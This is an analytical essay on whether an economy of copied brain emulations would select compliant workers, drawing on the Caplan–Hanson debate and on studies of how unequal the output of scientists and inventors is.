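# Could a few independent innovators supply the new ideas for a workforce selected to comply?

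## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A brain emulation is hypothetical software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Economists and futurists have argued about what a labour market full of emulations would look like, and part of that argument concerns obedience. Employers who could copy any mind they liked might choose people who do as they're told, and such people may be poor at producing new ideas.

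Suppose a pump maker needs a million workers. It can scan one person, train the resulting software for the job, and run a million copies. Among the competent candidates, the managers choose someone who follows instructions, works long hours and doesn't haggle. Some years later, a rival brings out a much better pump. To develop it first, the firm would have needed a worker who noticed that the standard design was wrong and said so to a superior who liked it. The managers had selected against that habit. An ordinary company hires a few awkward people despite its screening, but this firm has none because all its workers have the same temperament.

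### Emulations, templates, copies and clans

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016), an economist at George Mason University, works out this kind of world in detail. He defines an emulation as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one human brain, so it has that person's mental habits and style. Workers come from a template, which is either the scanned person or a stored state of that person's emulation, such as its state just after a training course. Loading the template onto blank hardware produces a copy, which is one running emulation. The copy starts with exactly the template's memories and habits, then diverges as it has its own experiences. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a clan.

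The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. In it, Google has a thousand openings for programmers, so it finds one very smart, very hard-working person and copies her a thousand times. If she needs sleep, the company can give her one good night, save the rested version, load it every morning and delete it when it tires. Hanson calls copies that last a day or less "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the worker would have learned from the task is lost. That loss matters here because it includes any half-formed ideas the copy had when it ended.

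Copying also lowers wages, because when any good worker is available in unlimited numbers, competition pushes pay down towards the cost of the hardware. Hanson thinks about a thousand scanned humans, plus a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within a factor of four of that cost. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In the book, he says the thousand most productive clans would earn most wages, and he compares their members with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. On either figure, the temperaments of a thousand people or fewer would predominate in the economy.

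The problem depends on Hanson's assumption that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, beyond a limited set of tweaks. An employer who wants a worker to be both obedient and original can't engineer the combination and has to find a person who already has it. This is a problem for the pump firm only if such people are hard to find, as they would be if the more obedient humans available for scanning tended to be less original.

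The technology is far off. As of September 2026, the largest brain map was of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons against the human brain's 86 billion, according to the Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. Even a map of that kind lacks the exact strength of each connection, which is one reason Mineault (2026) insisted in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks unlikely. The question about obedience and invention still matters despite the bad forecast, because it is about people and what employers want from them.

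The problem would also remain if innovation mattered less in an emulation economy than it does now. Hanson expects this because more of that economy's growth would come from adding inputs (more hardware, more copies), but he says innovation would still matter greatly. A firm that can multiply its workers at will can be overtaken by another that does the same with a better design.

### Would employers choose docile minds?

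Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, made the case that emulations would be obedient in a review of the book for the economics site Econlib (2016). Hanson reasons by analogy that emulations, being copies of people, will do what people usually do in the same situation. But he also holds that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. An analogy with ordinary people would then mislead on almost every point. Later that month, again on Econlib (2016), he wrote that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory settles the matter. He seems to be right about that, which should lower confidence in his own forecast as well as in Hanson's.

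His economic argument, made on Econlib in July 2016, is that docile slaves earn their owners more than defiant ones because the owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this purpose. An employer who can choose which mind to copy can get compliant workers without that expense.

Caplan set out the full argument on Econlib in five steps:

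1. Most humans would not see emulations as human, and neither would their legal systems.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in.
3. Morality and law aside, an employer has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is ignorance of what they can do, and the reason is weaker still when the employer can select for docility.
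4. Copying removes the ignorance. The employer runs a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, records what they achieve, and punishes every later copy that falls short.
5. Human control would not erode as the economy grew, because workers bred for docility are unlikely to organise a revolt.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he does not regard this as a bad outcome.

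For innovation, the fourth step is the weak one. An employer can time how long a copy takes to fix a known fault and hold the next copy to that time. There is no such benchmark for an idea nobody has had, and an employer can't easily tell a copy that is withholding an idea from one that has none. In a comment under the same post, Peter McCluskey argued that Caplan's information would be good only if tasks stayed uniform for long periods, and that emulations might run about a thousand times faster than humans. An owner who checked on a worker once a day would leave three or four years of the worker's time between checks. McCluskey expected firms controlled so tightly from outside to lose to firms whose managers had more discretion.

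Hanson began his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, by conceding that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and more devoted to work than people are today. Workers have already varied a great deal in both respects. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and employees in rich countries now put up with open ranking and dominance that most foragers would have refused. He thought the extreme version implausible because threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and most jobs require more than that. An employer who wants workers to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others has to motivate them some other way.

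Caplan replied on Econlib that this research describes workers who are free to quit. He wrote that terror motivates even complex work when workers can't leave, and gave the Soviet nuclear programme as an example. His objection to the research is fair, but a single example doesn't establish his general claim about terror.

So Hanson asked Caplan for citations. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had drawn on dozens of articles about what makes workers productive and had never seen one that found robot-like workers to be the most productive in modern jobs. The most productive people he knew weren't like that either. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, he suggested a mechanism. Alexander had feared an economy of emulations drugged until they thought about nothing except the task in front of them. Hanson replied that a wandering mind loses time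 on the immediate task but helps its owner search for hidden problems and opportunities. The pump firm had too little of this kind of searching.

Caplan had pointed Hanson to the economics of slavery, and Hanson then reported what he learned from it in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. Owners relied on pain and close control for work such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. For jobs that required discretion, attentiveness or creativity, they more often let slaves manage the details and keep some of their earnings. Most jobs in an emulation economy would be complex, so Hanson expected full control to be inefficient for most of them. He concluded that neither the literature on choosing employees nor the literature on choosing slaves puts much emphasis on docility.

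That conclusion is less well supported than it sounds. Hanson called his reading a quick review, and he reported finding no data on docility among slaves, which doesn't show that owners were indifferent to it. He also noted that slaves in the American South sold for more when the seller guaranteed that they would not run away, so buyers were paying extra for something close to compliance. (Artisan skills raised the price too, which fits Hanson's conclusion better.) The hiring research has a different limitation. Employers today choose among the few people who apply and can rarely hold out for the most obedient of all competent workers, so their modest interest in docility may partly reflect how little of it they can get.

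### Docility and the five personality dimensions

Psychologists commonly describe personality by where a person falls on each of five dimensions. Openness is curiosity and interest in new ideas. Conscientiousness is orderliness and persistence. Extraversion is sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness is warmth, trust and a readiness to go along with others. Psychologists call people at the low end of this dimension disagreeable, meaning that they are argumentative, headstrong and not much concerned with pleasing others. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety and other bad moods.

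Docility isn't one of the Big Five personality traits, but Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that researchers group it with words such as "submissive", "dependent" and "pliant" under a trait called passivity. Passivity correlates most strongly with high neuroticism, and also with high agreeableness and low openness. Of these three traits, Hanson says, only agreeableness is associated with better work in most present-day jobs. Neuroticism lowers a worker's output, and whether openness helps depends on the job.

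If that placement is right, an employer who screened only for docility would tend to get people who are easier to manage but also more anxious and less curious than average. A careful employer would look for agreeable people who are also calm and conscientious. This is close to Hanson's prediction that emulations will be smart, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and not neurotic. He also expects them to behave like people who get and keep power today, which includes flattering their bosses more and criticising them less.

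The two economists therefore agree more on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Caplan expects workers with almost no personality and Hanson expects workers with plenty, but in both forecasts bosses hear less disagreement than they do now. Even if Caplan is wrong about slavery, the pump firm would have a milder form of the same problem with talented, cheerful, well-paid workers who would rather not tell the chief engineer that the design is bad.

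### The split workforce

Caplan and Hanson debated their dispute live in New York in the autumn of 2016. According to *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016), Caplan said that people would scan only the most docile and efficient workers, much as they had bred dogs from wolves, while Hanson said that chief executives would still want the most brilliant ones. In an audience poll, equal numbers had changed their minds in each direction.

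Both could be right about different jobs. In a split workforce, an employer would fill nearly every post with compliant workers, selected for their readiness to follow instructions and accept the terms on offer, and keep a few posts for independent innovators, who choose their own problems and methods and may contradict their superiors. The pump firm would scan a handful of people with a record of important inventions, run copies of them in a separate department, and have the compliant majority build, sell and maintain what they design.

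The proposal is attractive because only a small group needs to have the expensive quality, independence. Suppose an independent copy costs twice as much to run and supervise as a compliant one, and one worker in a hundred is independent. The firm's labour bill rises by one per cent. If nearly all the valuable ideas come from the independent workers, the firm regains its capacity to innovate at very little expense. Copying also increases the supply of inventors. A company today has to compete for the few outstanding inventors alive, each of whom can work in only one place at a time.

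Neither Hanson nor Caplan proposed this arrangement in their 2016 exchange. The closest they came was in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It. Hanson holds that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and Caplan asked whether that pattern wouldn't reverse if all the innovators were copies of a few similar people. Hanson answered that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking. *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's July summary of the dispute on Overcoming Bias, does not mention the question. The case for a split workforce has to draw on several separate literatures, including studies of how scientific output is distributed, personality psychology, research on how firms organise invention, and the history of states that tried to get discoveries out of people they did not trust.

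The proposal is a compromise between Caplan and Hanson. Caplan would have to accept that some workers produce more when left alone, although he thinks fear works on scientists too. Hanson's main objection to docility was that most jobs need initiative, and he would have to accept that most can do without it.

The proposal needs seven claims to hold together, and reasonable odds on each of them don't add up to good odds on the whole. If every claim had a four-in-five chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all seven would be true about one time in five. The claims are these:

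1. **Output is skewed.** Most people who do research or invent things produce little, and a few produce a large share of the total. The share that matters most is the share of breakthroughs, the rare innovations of very high value. If good ideas come evenly from everyone, reserving autonomy for a few throws most of them away.
2. **The skew follows the person.** A scan captures a brain. It doesn't capture the laboratory, the colleagues or the lucky year. If those explain why some people achieve so much more than others, copies of a star could turn out to be ordinary.
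3. **Employers can identify the best.** Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, who have records to judge. He expects later scans to use promising children, who have almost none.
4. **The best innovators need independence.** If they would do equally well under orders, or under threat as Caplan believes, the employer can select everyone for compliance and has no reason to split the workforce. This is the one claim whose failure would be good news for the employer.
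5. **The rest are not needed for innovation.** Compliant workers see the customers, the machines and the faults. If a large part of progress consists of small improvements, minor changes to a product or procedure that are valuable because there are so many of them, then the people best placed to make them are the ones the employer has chosen for keeping quiet.
6. **The split lasts.** Managers would have to leave the independent department alone in bad years as well as good ones, and the compliant majority would have to take up ideas from people quite unlike themselves. Rivals must also not be able to undercut the firm by doing without independent innovators and copying its designs.
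7. **Someone can control the independent part.** An employer who prefers compliant workers presumably fears what the other kind might do. The split workforce gives autonomy to the most capable people in the organisation, selects them partly for their willingness to defy superiors, and makes the firm's future depend on them.

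## How unequal is the output of researchers and inventors?

If the pump firm lets the best 1 per cent of its engineers work as they like and tells the rest to follow instructions, most studies suggest it would keep between a twentieth and a quarter of its inventing. That is the share of total output that comes from the top 1 per cent of researchers or inventors. The top tenth produce about a third to a half. These shares are large for so few people, but the split workforce makes sense only if the few produce nearly all the valuable ideas, and most of these studies count papers and patents of every quality. The top group's share of very valuable work seems to be larger, though the evidence for that is thinner.

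### Lotka's rule and later counts of papers

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka used *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature, to count how many papers each senior author had published between 1907 and 1916. He also made a smaller count of physicists. In both groups, the number of people with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. For every hundred chemists with a single paper, about 25 had two, eleven had three and one had ten. Coile (1977) noted in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* that about 60 per cent of authors contributed only once.

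Lotka's rule is least reliable for the most prolific authors, the group the proposal is about. Under the rule, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so their combined output is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the top group has no definite share of the total unless we set a maximum number of papers per author. *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2017) criticises Lotka for leaving out the most productive authors when he fitted his line.

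Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, had already re-examined the data on all 6,891 chemists and found that a curve with a steeper drop at the high end fits significantly better. The top 1 per cent of chemists wrote about 30 per cent of the papers if the inverse-square rule holds up to 346 papers, the largest number in the data, but about 17 per cent if Smolinsky's curve is right.

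In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half the work in a field is done by a number of people roughly equal to the square root of its membership (Hoisl 2005, *A Closer Look at Inventor Productivity*). In a field of 10,000 people, that would be 100 people, or the top 1 per cent. Recent national counts show much less concentration. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that the top 1 per cent of Polish scientists produced about a tenth of the country's publications over three decades, and the top 10 per cent about half. Kwiek (2015), in *The European research elite*, found almost the same share for the top 10 per cent among 17,211 academics in eleven countries.

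A much larger count gives a more extreme result. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, the first chapter of *The Science of Science*, fewer than 1 per cent of more than 15 million scientists published at least one paper every year from 1996 to 2011, but that group produced 41.7 per cent of all papers. Joint authorship inflates this share, because a paper counts for the group if any of its authors belongs to it. The 15 million also include everyone who published a single paper and then left science, so the group would make up a larger percentage of the career researchers an employer would choose among.

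### Shockley's eight hurdles

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, collected publication records from national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven while managing a group at Bell Laboratories. Most researchers there had published very little, and a few had published many times the average. To explain the difference, he suggested in 1957 that a researcher who publishes a paper has to find a good problem, make progress with it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and make the changes referees ask for.

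Failing at any one of these means no paper, so the chances multiply. Someone who clears each hurdle half the time finishes one project in 256. Someone 50 per cent better at every step clears each hurdle three-quarters of the time and finishes about one in ten. The second researcher isn't astonishing at anything but publishes about 26 times as much, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. (*Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on gwern.net, includes a simulation that gives the same figure.)

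Multiplication also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. The logarithm of output should therefore be roughly normal across researchers. Output itself then has a lognormal distribution, with many researchers at the low end and a long tail of very productive ones.

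If output is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the top group's share of output depends only on that curve's standard deviation, σ. The top 1 per cent of people are those more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. Counting papers instead of people means weighting each person by their output, which moves the curve to the right by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The top 1 per cent's share of output is the part of the shifted curve above 2.326, which is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. For the top tenth, 1.282 replaces 2.326.

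| σ | Output at the 90th percentile, as a multiple of output at the 10th | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 47 | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 168 | 37% | 76% |

Differences in skill needn't be huge to produce a σ of 1 or 1.5. With eight independent hurdles, σ is 1 if someone one standard deviation above average at a hurdle is about 42 per cent better at it than the average person, and 1.5 if that person is about 70 per cent better. If people who are good at one hurdle tend to be good at the others, which seems likely, smaller differences would produce the same σ.

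The formula is only a rough guide to the share produced by the very top. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows that a lognormal curve fits the publication counts of more than 3 million authors in a database of scientific and technical literature. But in Poland, the top tenth of researchers wrote about half the papers. From that, the formula would predict that the top 1 per cent wrote about 15 per cent of the papers, but they wrote about 10 per cent.

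Several of Shockley's hurdles also have little to do with having ideas. If the pump firm had a brilliant engineer who never finished a report, a compliant colleague could write it for her. Researchers differ in how many papers they publish partly because some finish more of their work than others, so an employer who picked its independent innovators by counting publications would partly be selecting for the ability to finish things.

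The newest large estimate, in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025), is based on a survey rather than on counts of papers. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding. A professor who would pay more for the same resources presumably expects to produce more science with them, and the economists converted the answers into estimates of productivity using a model of how professors divide their time.

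Within a broad field, the professor at the 90th percentile was estimated to be about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. In narrower comparisons the ratio was about 29. Assuming productivity is lognormal, the top 1 per cent would produce about 22 per cent of the science at the first ratio, or 16 per cent at the second, if everyone had equal resources. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds. The estimates depend on hypothetical choices and on professors' beliefs about themselves, and they don't separate lasting ability from advantages built up over a career.

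### Inventors inside and outside firms

Unlike professors, the pump firm's engineers mostly don't choose their own problems, so inventors in corporate research departments are a closer comparison. In 1995, Francis Narin and Anthony Breitzman applied Lotka's approach to patents from the research departments of four semiconductor firms. As Hoisl reports, they found that the top 1 per cent of inventors had five to ten times as many patents as the average inventor, and the top tenth had at least three to four times as many. That gives the top 1 per cent about 5 to 10 per cent of the patents and the top tenth at least 30 to 40 per cent. Four firms in one industry is a small sample, but these shares are too low for a handful of people to have done nearly all the inventing there.

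In 2004 the German company Siemens gave awards to 13 inventors who had made about 600 inventions between them, roughly 7.5 per cent of all the inventions reported that year in a company with 50,000 research and development staff. This looks like a better case for the proposal, but it works out at about 46 inventions each, or nearly one a week. Nobody produces breakthroughs at that rate, so the total must include many small improvements, shared credits or both.

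Holger Ernst and co-authors (2000) tried to deal with this problem by weighting patents for quality. They studied 43 German companies in chemicals, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering. They found that a small group of key inventors, who had many high-quality patent applications, accounted for most of a company's technological performance.

PatentWorld's *Superstar concentration, prolific inventors, and citation impact* reports that the 5 per cent of inventors with the most patents accounted for 63.2 per cent of patents granted in 2024, up from 26 per cent earlier in a series that begins in 1976. PatentWorld's *Career patterns, serial innovation, and inventor survival* reports that 43 per cent of inventors have only one patent. Some of the rise in the top group's share may be due to the way the data were collected, since no inventor could have a long record when the series had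 just begun. Larger teams would also raise the share if a patent counts for the top group whenever one of its inventors belongs to it. The figures are therefore not good evidence that talent has become more than twice as concentrated.

*Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of individual American inventors, linked patent records to tax returns for 1.2 million people. The median inventor had applied for one patent and received one citation. The top 1 per cent of inventors earned 22 per cent of all inventors' income, based on each person's average earnings between the ages of 40 and 50.

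That number supports the proposal less than it first appears to. The top 1 per cent of the whole American population took about 23 per cent of income in the mid-2000s, so inventors' incomes are about as unequal as everyone else's. They are more unequal than incomes in medicine or law, which suggests that something about inventing, or who becomes an inventor, produces some very high incomes. But little of the money comes directly from patents. Five years after a highly cited patent, royalties make up less than 3 per cent of its inventor's income.

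Income follows influence to some extent. Inventors in the top 1 per cent by citations earned more than $1 million a year on average in their forties. But only about 19 per cent of "superstar inventors", those with the most impactful patents, were among the top 1 per cent of American earners between 2000 and 2016, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026). An employer who looked for templates only among those earners would miss about four in five superstar inventors.

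The lognormal formula underestimates the top inventors' share of income in the tax data, the opposite of its error in the Polish case. The inventors' median income was $114,000 and their mean was $192,000. A lognormal distribution with that median and mean would give the top 1 per cent about 10 per cent of the income, less than half of what they received.

### Does the choice of measure create the skew?

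In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples, using measures such as papers in leading journals, award nominations and election wins. In the great majority of samples, a power law (the family of steep curves to which Lotka's rule belongs) fitted better than a normal curve. Personnel psychologists have usually assumed that performance at work follows a normal curve, with most people near the average and nobody enormously far above it.

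If O'Boyle and Aguinis are right, extreme inequality isn't unique to science. But their test can't settle which skewed distribution is right, because fitting better than a normal curve is a low standard. *Leaky Pipelines* notes more generally that researchers who fit power laws don't always compare them carefully with the lognormal, which sometimes fits better.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that the choice of measure creates much of the skew. A count of rare successes will look skewed even when the underlying performance doesn't. Usain Bolt won the 2016 Olympic 100 metres final in 9.81 seconds, ahead of Justin Gatlin in 9.89 and Andre De Grasse in 9.91. Their times differed by only about 1 per cent, but Bolt won the race's one gold medal and the other two won none.

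The same thing can happen with papers. Suppose the quality of a researcher's papers follows a bell curve, and one researcher's average is one standard deviation above another's. The stronger researcher has about 17 times as many papers that are at least three standard deviations above the weaker one's average, although most of their work overlaps in quality.

This is a good objection to using award counts to describe how well people do ordinary jobs. It is a much weaker objection to the split workforce, because the pump firm wants breakthroughs, and a breakthrough is by definition work that clears a very high bar. It also matters for selection, because if the person with 17 times as many breakthroughs is only moderately better on an ordinary day, an employer who watches candidates on ordinary days may well pick the wrong one.

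### Prolific inventors and valuable inventions

Some people make many more inventions than others, some inventions are worth far more than others, and some people make many more valuable inventions than others. People who argue from skewed output often treat these three facts as one. The split workforce would work only if valuable inventions are concentrated in a few people, which neither of the first two facts guarantees.

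Some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred papers, though they rarely get credit for the ideas. *Productivity of a Scientist* concludes that great scientists tend to be very productive, but that most productive scientists never make a lasting contribution. By 1954, the psychologist Wayne Dennis had studied leading European scientists and 71 members of America's National Academy of Sciences. Almost all the highly productive ones had become eminent enough to appear in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or in histories of their fields. But he sampled only distinguished scientists, so he couldn't show how many prolific ones are forgotten.

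The value of single works varies greatly even within one career. *Does Excellence Correspond to Universal Inequality Level?* (Biswas, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) found that citations are spread very unequally across each researcher's own publications, and even more unequally for Nobel laureates. So a firm that ran copies of a laureate should expect most of the copies' work to have far less influence than the work that made the laureate famous.

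The best evidence that valuable work is concentrated in a few people comes from the count of 15 million scientists. Fewer than 1 per cent of them published every year, but this group published 41.7 per cent of all papers and 87.1 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations. A paper from the group was about nine times as likely as any other paper to be cited that often. This is much closer to what the proposal requires than anything in the patent studies, but joint authorship is a bigger problem here, because a paper is credited to the group even if only one of its authors is a member.

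Kwiek and Roszka find something similar with a different measure. Among 144,314 Polish scientists, the most productive tenth differed from the rest almost entirely in how much they published in top journals. But the study's productivity measure gives extra weight to prestigious journals, which accounts for some of that gap. Citations have a related weakness, because they reflect the author's reputation and the journal's prestige as well as the quality of the work.

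Even a perfect count of breakthroughs per person could mislead the pump firm. Suppose a thousand equally able engineers each make ten inventions, and each invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a breakthrough. On average, the engineers will make ten breakthroughs, nearly always by ten different people, so about 1 per cent of them will have made all the breakthroughs. If the firm then gives autonomy only to those ten and they carry on as before, it should expect one-tenth of a breakthrough from the next round of inventions, compared with ten from the full thousand.

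## Does the inequality come from the person, from luck or from the workplace?

The ten engineers in that example owed their breakthroughs entirely to luck, and one lucky success can also make later ones more likely. Suppose two equally able engineers at the pump firm start with one success each. The firm assigns each new project to one of them at random, with odds proportional to their past successes, and every project succeeds. After many projects, each engineer's share of the successes is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of them has at least 90%.

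Early success attracts money, assistants and attention, which make further success more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Robert Merton called a related pattern the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more recognition for their contributions than unknown ones do. Michlbauer and Zwick (2021), in *Precocious Inventors*, point out that a skewed distribution of patents doesn't prove cumulative advantage, because unequal talent and persistence would also produce one. The skew doesn't prove unequal talent either, since cumulative advantage could have produced it.

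An employer who plans to copy a star inventor needs to know which explanation is right, because a scan captures only the inventor's talent. If the star also relied on an excellent laboratory, the firm will have to build a similar one, and its compliant workers might then do nearly as well there.

### Inventors who change employers

When an inventor moves to another company, we can see how much of the old performance moves too. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, used 37 years of American patents to separate the contributions of inventors and firms. Their data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed corporations, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?*

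The method treats an inventor's output in a year as the sum of an inventor effect, which the person carries from job to job, a firm effect, which everyone at the firm shares, and a remainder. For example, suppose Ana and Ben work for a pump firm, where Ana files five patents a year and Ben files three. Ben then moves to a rival firm, where he files two a year and his new colleague Carla files six. Ben carries the same inventor effect to both firms, so working at the pump firm must add one more patent a year than working at the rival. Carla files only one more patent a year than Ana, but she would file two more if they worked at the same firm.

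Ana and Carla never changed jobs, but Ben's move lets us compare them. Without it, we couldn't tell whether Carla was a better inventor or had a better employer. In real data, thousands of people like Ben link the firms, and a computer finds the inventor and firm effects that best fit all the records at once.

In a 2018 working paper, the same economists attributed 23 to 29 per cent of the observed variance in output to inventors and 3 to 5 per cent to firms. (Variance is a standard measure of how widely results are spread.) In the published version, they estimated that inventors' human capital was 5 to 10 times as important as firms' capabilities. This is the best evidence that inventors would stay productive after moving to a different employer, which is roughly what a copy would have to do.

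Still, in the working paper's estimates, about two-thirds or more of the variance comes from everything else, including luck. The estimates also cover only repeat inventors, so they omit the many people who patent only once. And Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that highly talented inventors tend to join firms that employ other talented inventors. If good colleagues make people more productive, and talented inventors have good colleagues wherever they go, some of the colleagues' contribution will look like the inventor's own talent.

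Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, applied the same method to 204,678 inventors at 5,722 American firms between 1970 and 2003. Only 16 per cent of the inventors changed employers, but their moves created links between firms that allowed the economists to compare 98 per cent of the sample. Inventors were six to eight times as important as firms in explaining both the number of patents and citations per patent.

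Part of that lead is probably a statistical artefact. Even if all inventors were identical and each year's output were pure chance, some would have better averages than others, because the study has only about six yearly observations for each. Inventor effects would then seem to explain about a sixth of the variance. Firm effects would seem to explain less than half of 1 per cent, because a firm's average covers nearly 300 observations and most of the luck cancels out. The measure that Liu and colleagues use to compare inventors with firms does not correct for this. Inventors probably do matter more than firms, but the ratio of six or eight to one is probably too high.

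Liu and colleagues also found that firms mattered about as much as inventors to the kind of inventing people did. They called a patent exploratory if at least 60 per cent of its citations were to patents the firm had neither filed nor cited in the previous five years, and exploitative if at least 60 per cent were to patents it had filed or cited in that time. The pump firm needed exploratory work from an engineer who would abandon the standard design. If it copied a brilliant inventor but put the copies in a department that rewards refinements of the old pump, it could get many refinements rather than a new design.

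Firms had even more influence over the direction of research when inventors found it harder to leave. Some American state courts adopted a doctrine that stops employees who know trade secrets from moving to other firms. Firms then became relatively more important in the choice between exploring and exploiting, but not in the number of patents or citations. An emulation owned by its employer would be much less free to leave than these inventors were, so its employer's research preferences would presumably matter even more.

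### A personal factor multiplied by luck

Patent studies of this kind measure luck only as part of the variation they leave unexplained. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to measure it directly in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each of their papers received in its first ten years.

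They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first one, but the number of papers they write at each stage explains this completely. Citations didn't build up before the most-cited paper or stay high after it.

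This makes success sound like a lottery, but physicists with equally long lists of papers had very different records. One physicist with about a hundred papers was cited heavily again and again, while another with as many papers almost never was. To account for both facts, Sinatra and colleagues proposed that a paper's citations are the product of two numbers:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper has after ten years, *Q* is a factor specific to the scientist that stays constant throughout a career, and *p* is drawn at random for each paper from the same distribution for all scientists. In this model, a project's potential is a matter of luck, and *Q* determines how much the scientist makes of it.

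Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances of the two parts add. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*. The personal factor therefore accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in the log citations of a single paper, and luck for the rest. A physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* gets about 2.9 times as many citations for a typical paper as the median physicist, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets about 9.4 times as many as one with median luck.

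The same numbers are much better for the split workforce if the goal is breakthroughs, defined here as papers among the most-cited thousandth of all papers. Under the model, the median physicist writes about one breakthrough per 3,200 papers, and the physicist at the 99th percentile writes about one per 97. Luck decides which paper it will be, but any given paper by the second physicist is about 33 times as likely to be a breakthrough. If *Q* is a property of the brain, then copying that physicist would be an excellent way to get more breakthroughs.

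There is good evidence that *Q* is stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it twice for each of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, once from the first half of the career and once from the second. In 95 per cent of cases the two values differed by no more than they would have if the papers had come in random order. But these physicists had all lasted 20 years in the profession, so the sample leaves out everyone who published a few papers and quit.

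The size of the personal factor is less certain. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the model to 28 fields in film, music, books and science. Luck accounted for just over half the variance in every field whose figure they discuss, from 51 per cent in classical music and hip-hop to 56 per cent in astronomy. That leaves nearly half for the personal factor, compared with 18 per cent in the earlier estimates for physicists. Their film data also show that one success is a poor guide to a person's *Q*. Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca* but has a *Q* of only 4.8, because none of his other films did nearly as well. Christopher Nolan, who has had many hits, has a *Q* of 1,719.

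### Is the stable factor ability or reputation?

*Q* might not reflect talent at all. Sinatra and colleagues concede that their equations would be the same if it reflected a scientist's education or institution, and that they don't know how far it does. For example, if a famous university's name attracted citations, a scientist who spent 30 years there would have a high and steady *Q*, but a scan of the scientist's brain wouldn't capture that advantage.

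Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, produced similar patterns in a simulation of 1,000 equally able scientists who each publish 25 papers. The first citations fall at random. After that, most citations are copied from earlier reference lists, and the rest are scientists citing themselves. A reference is more likely to be copied if the cited author already has many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations didn't depend on the author, that would happen about once in 500 runs.

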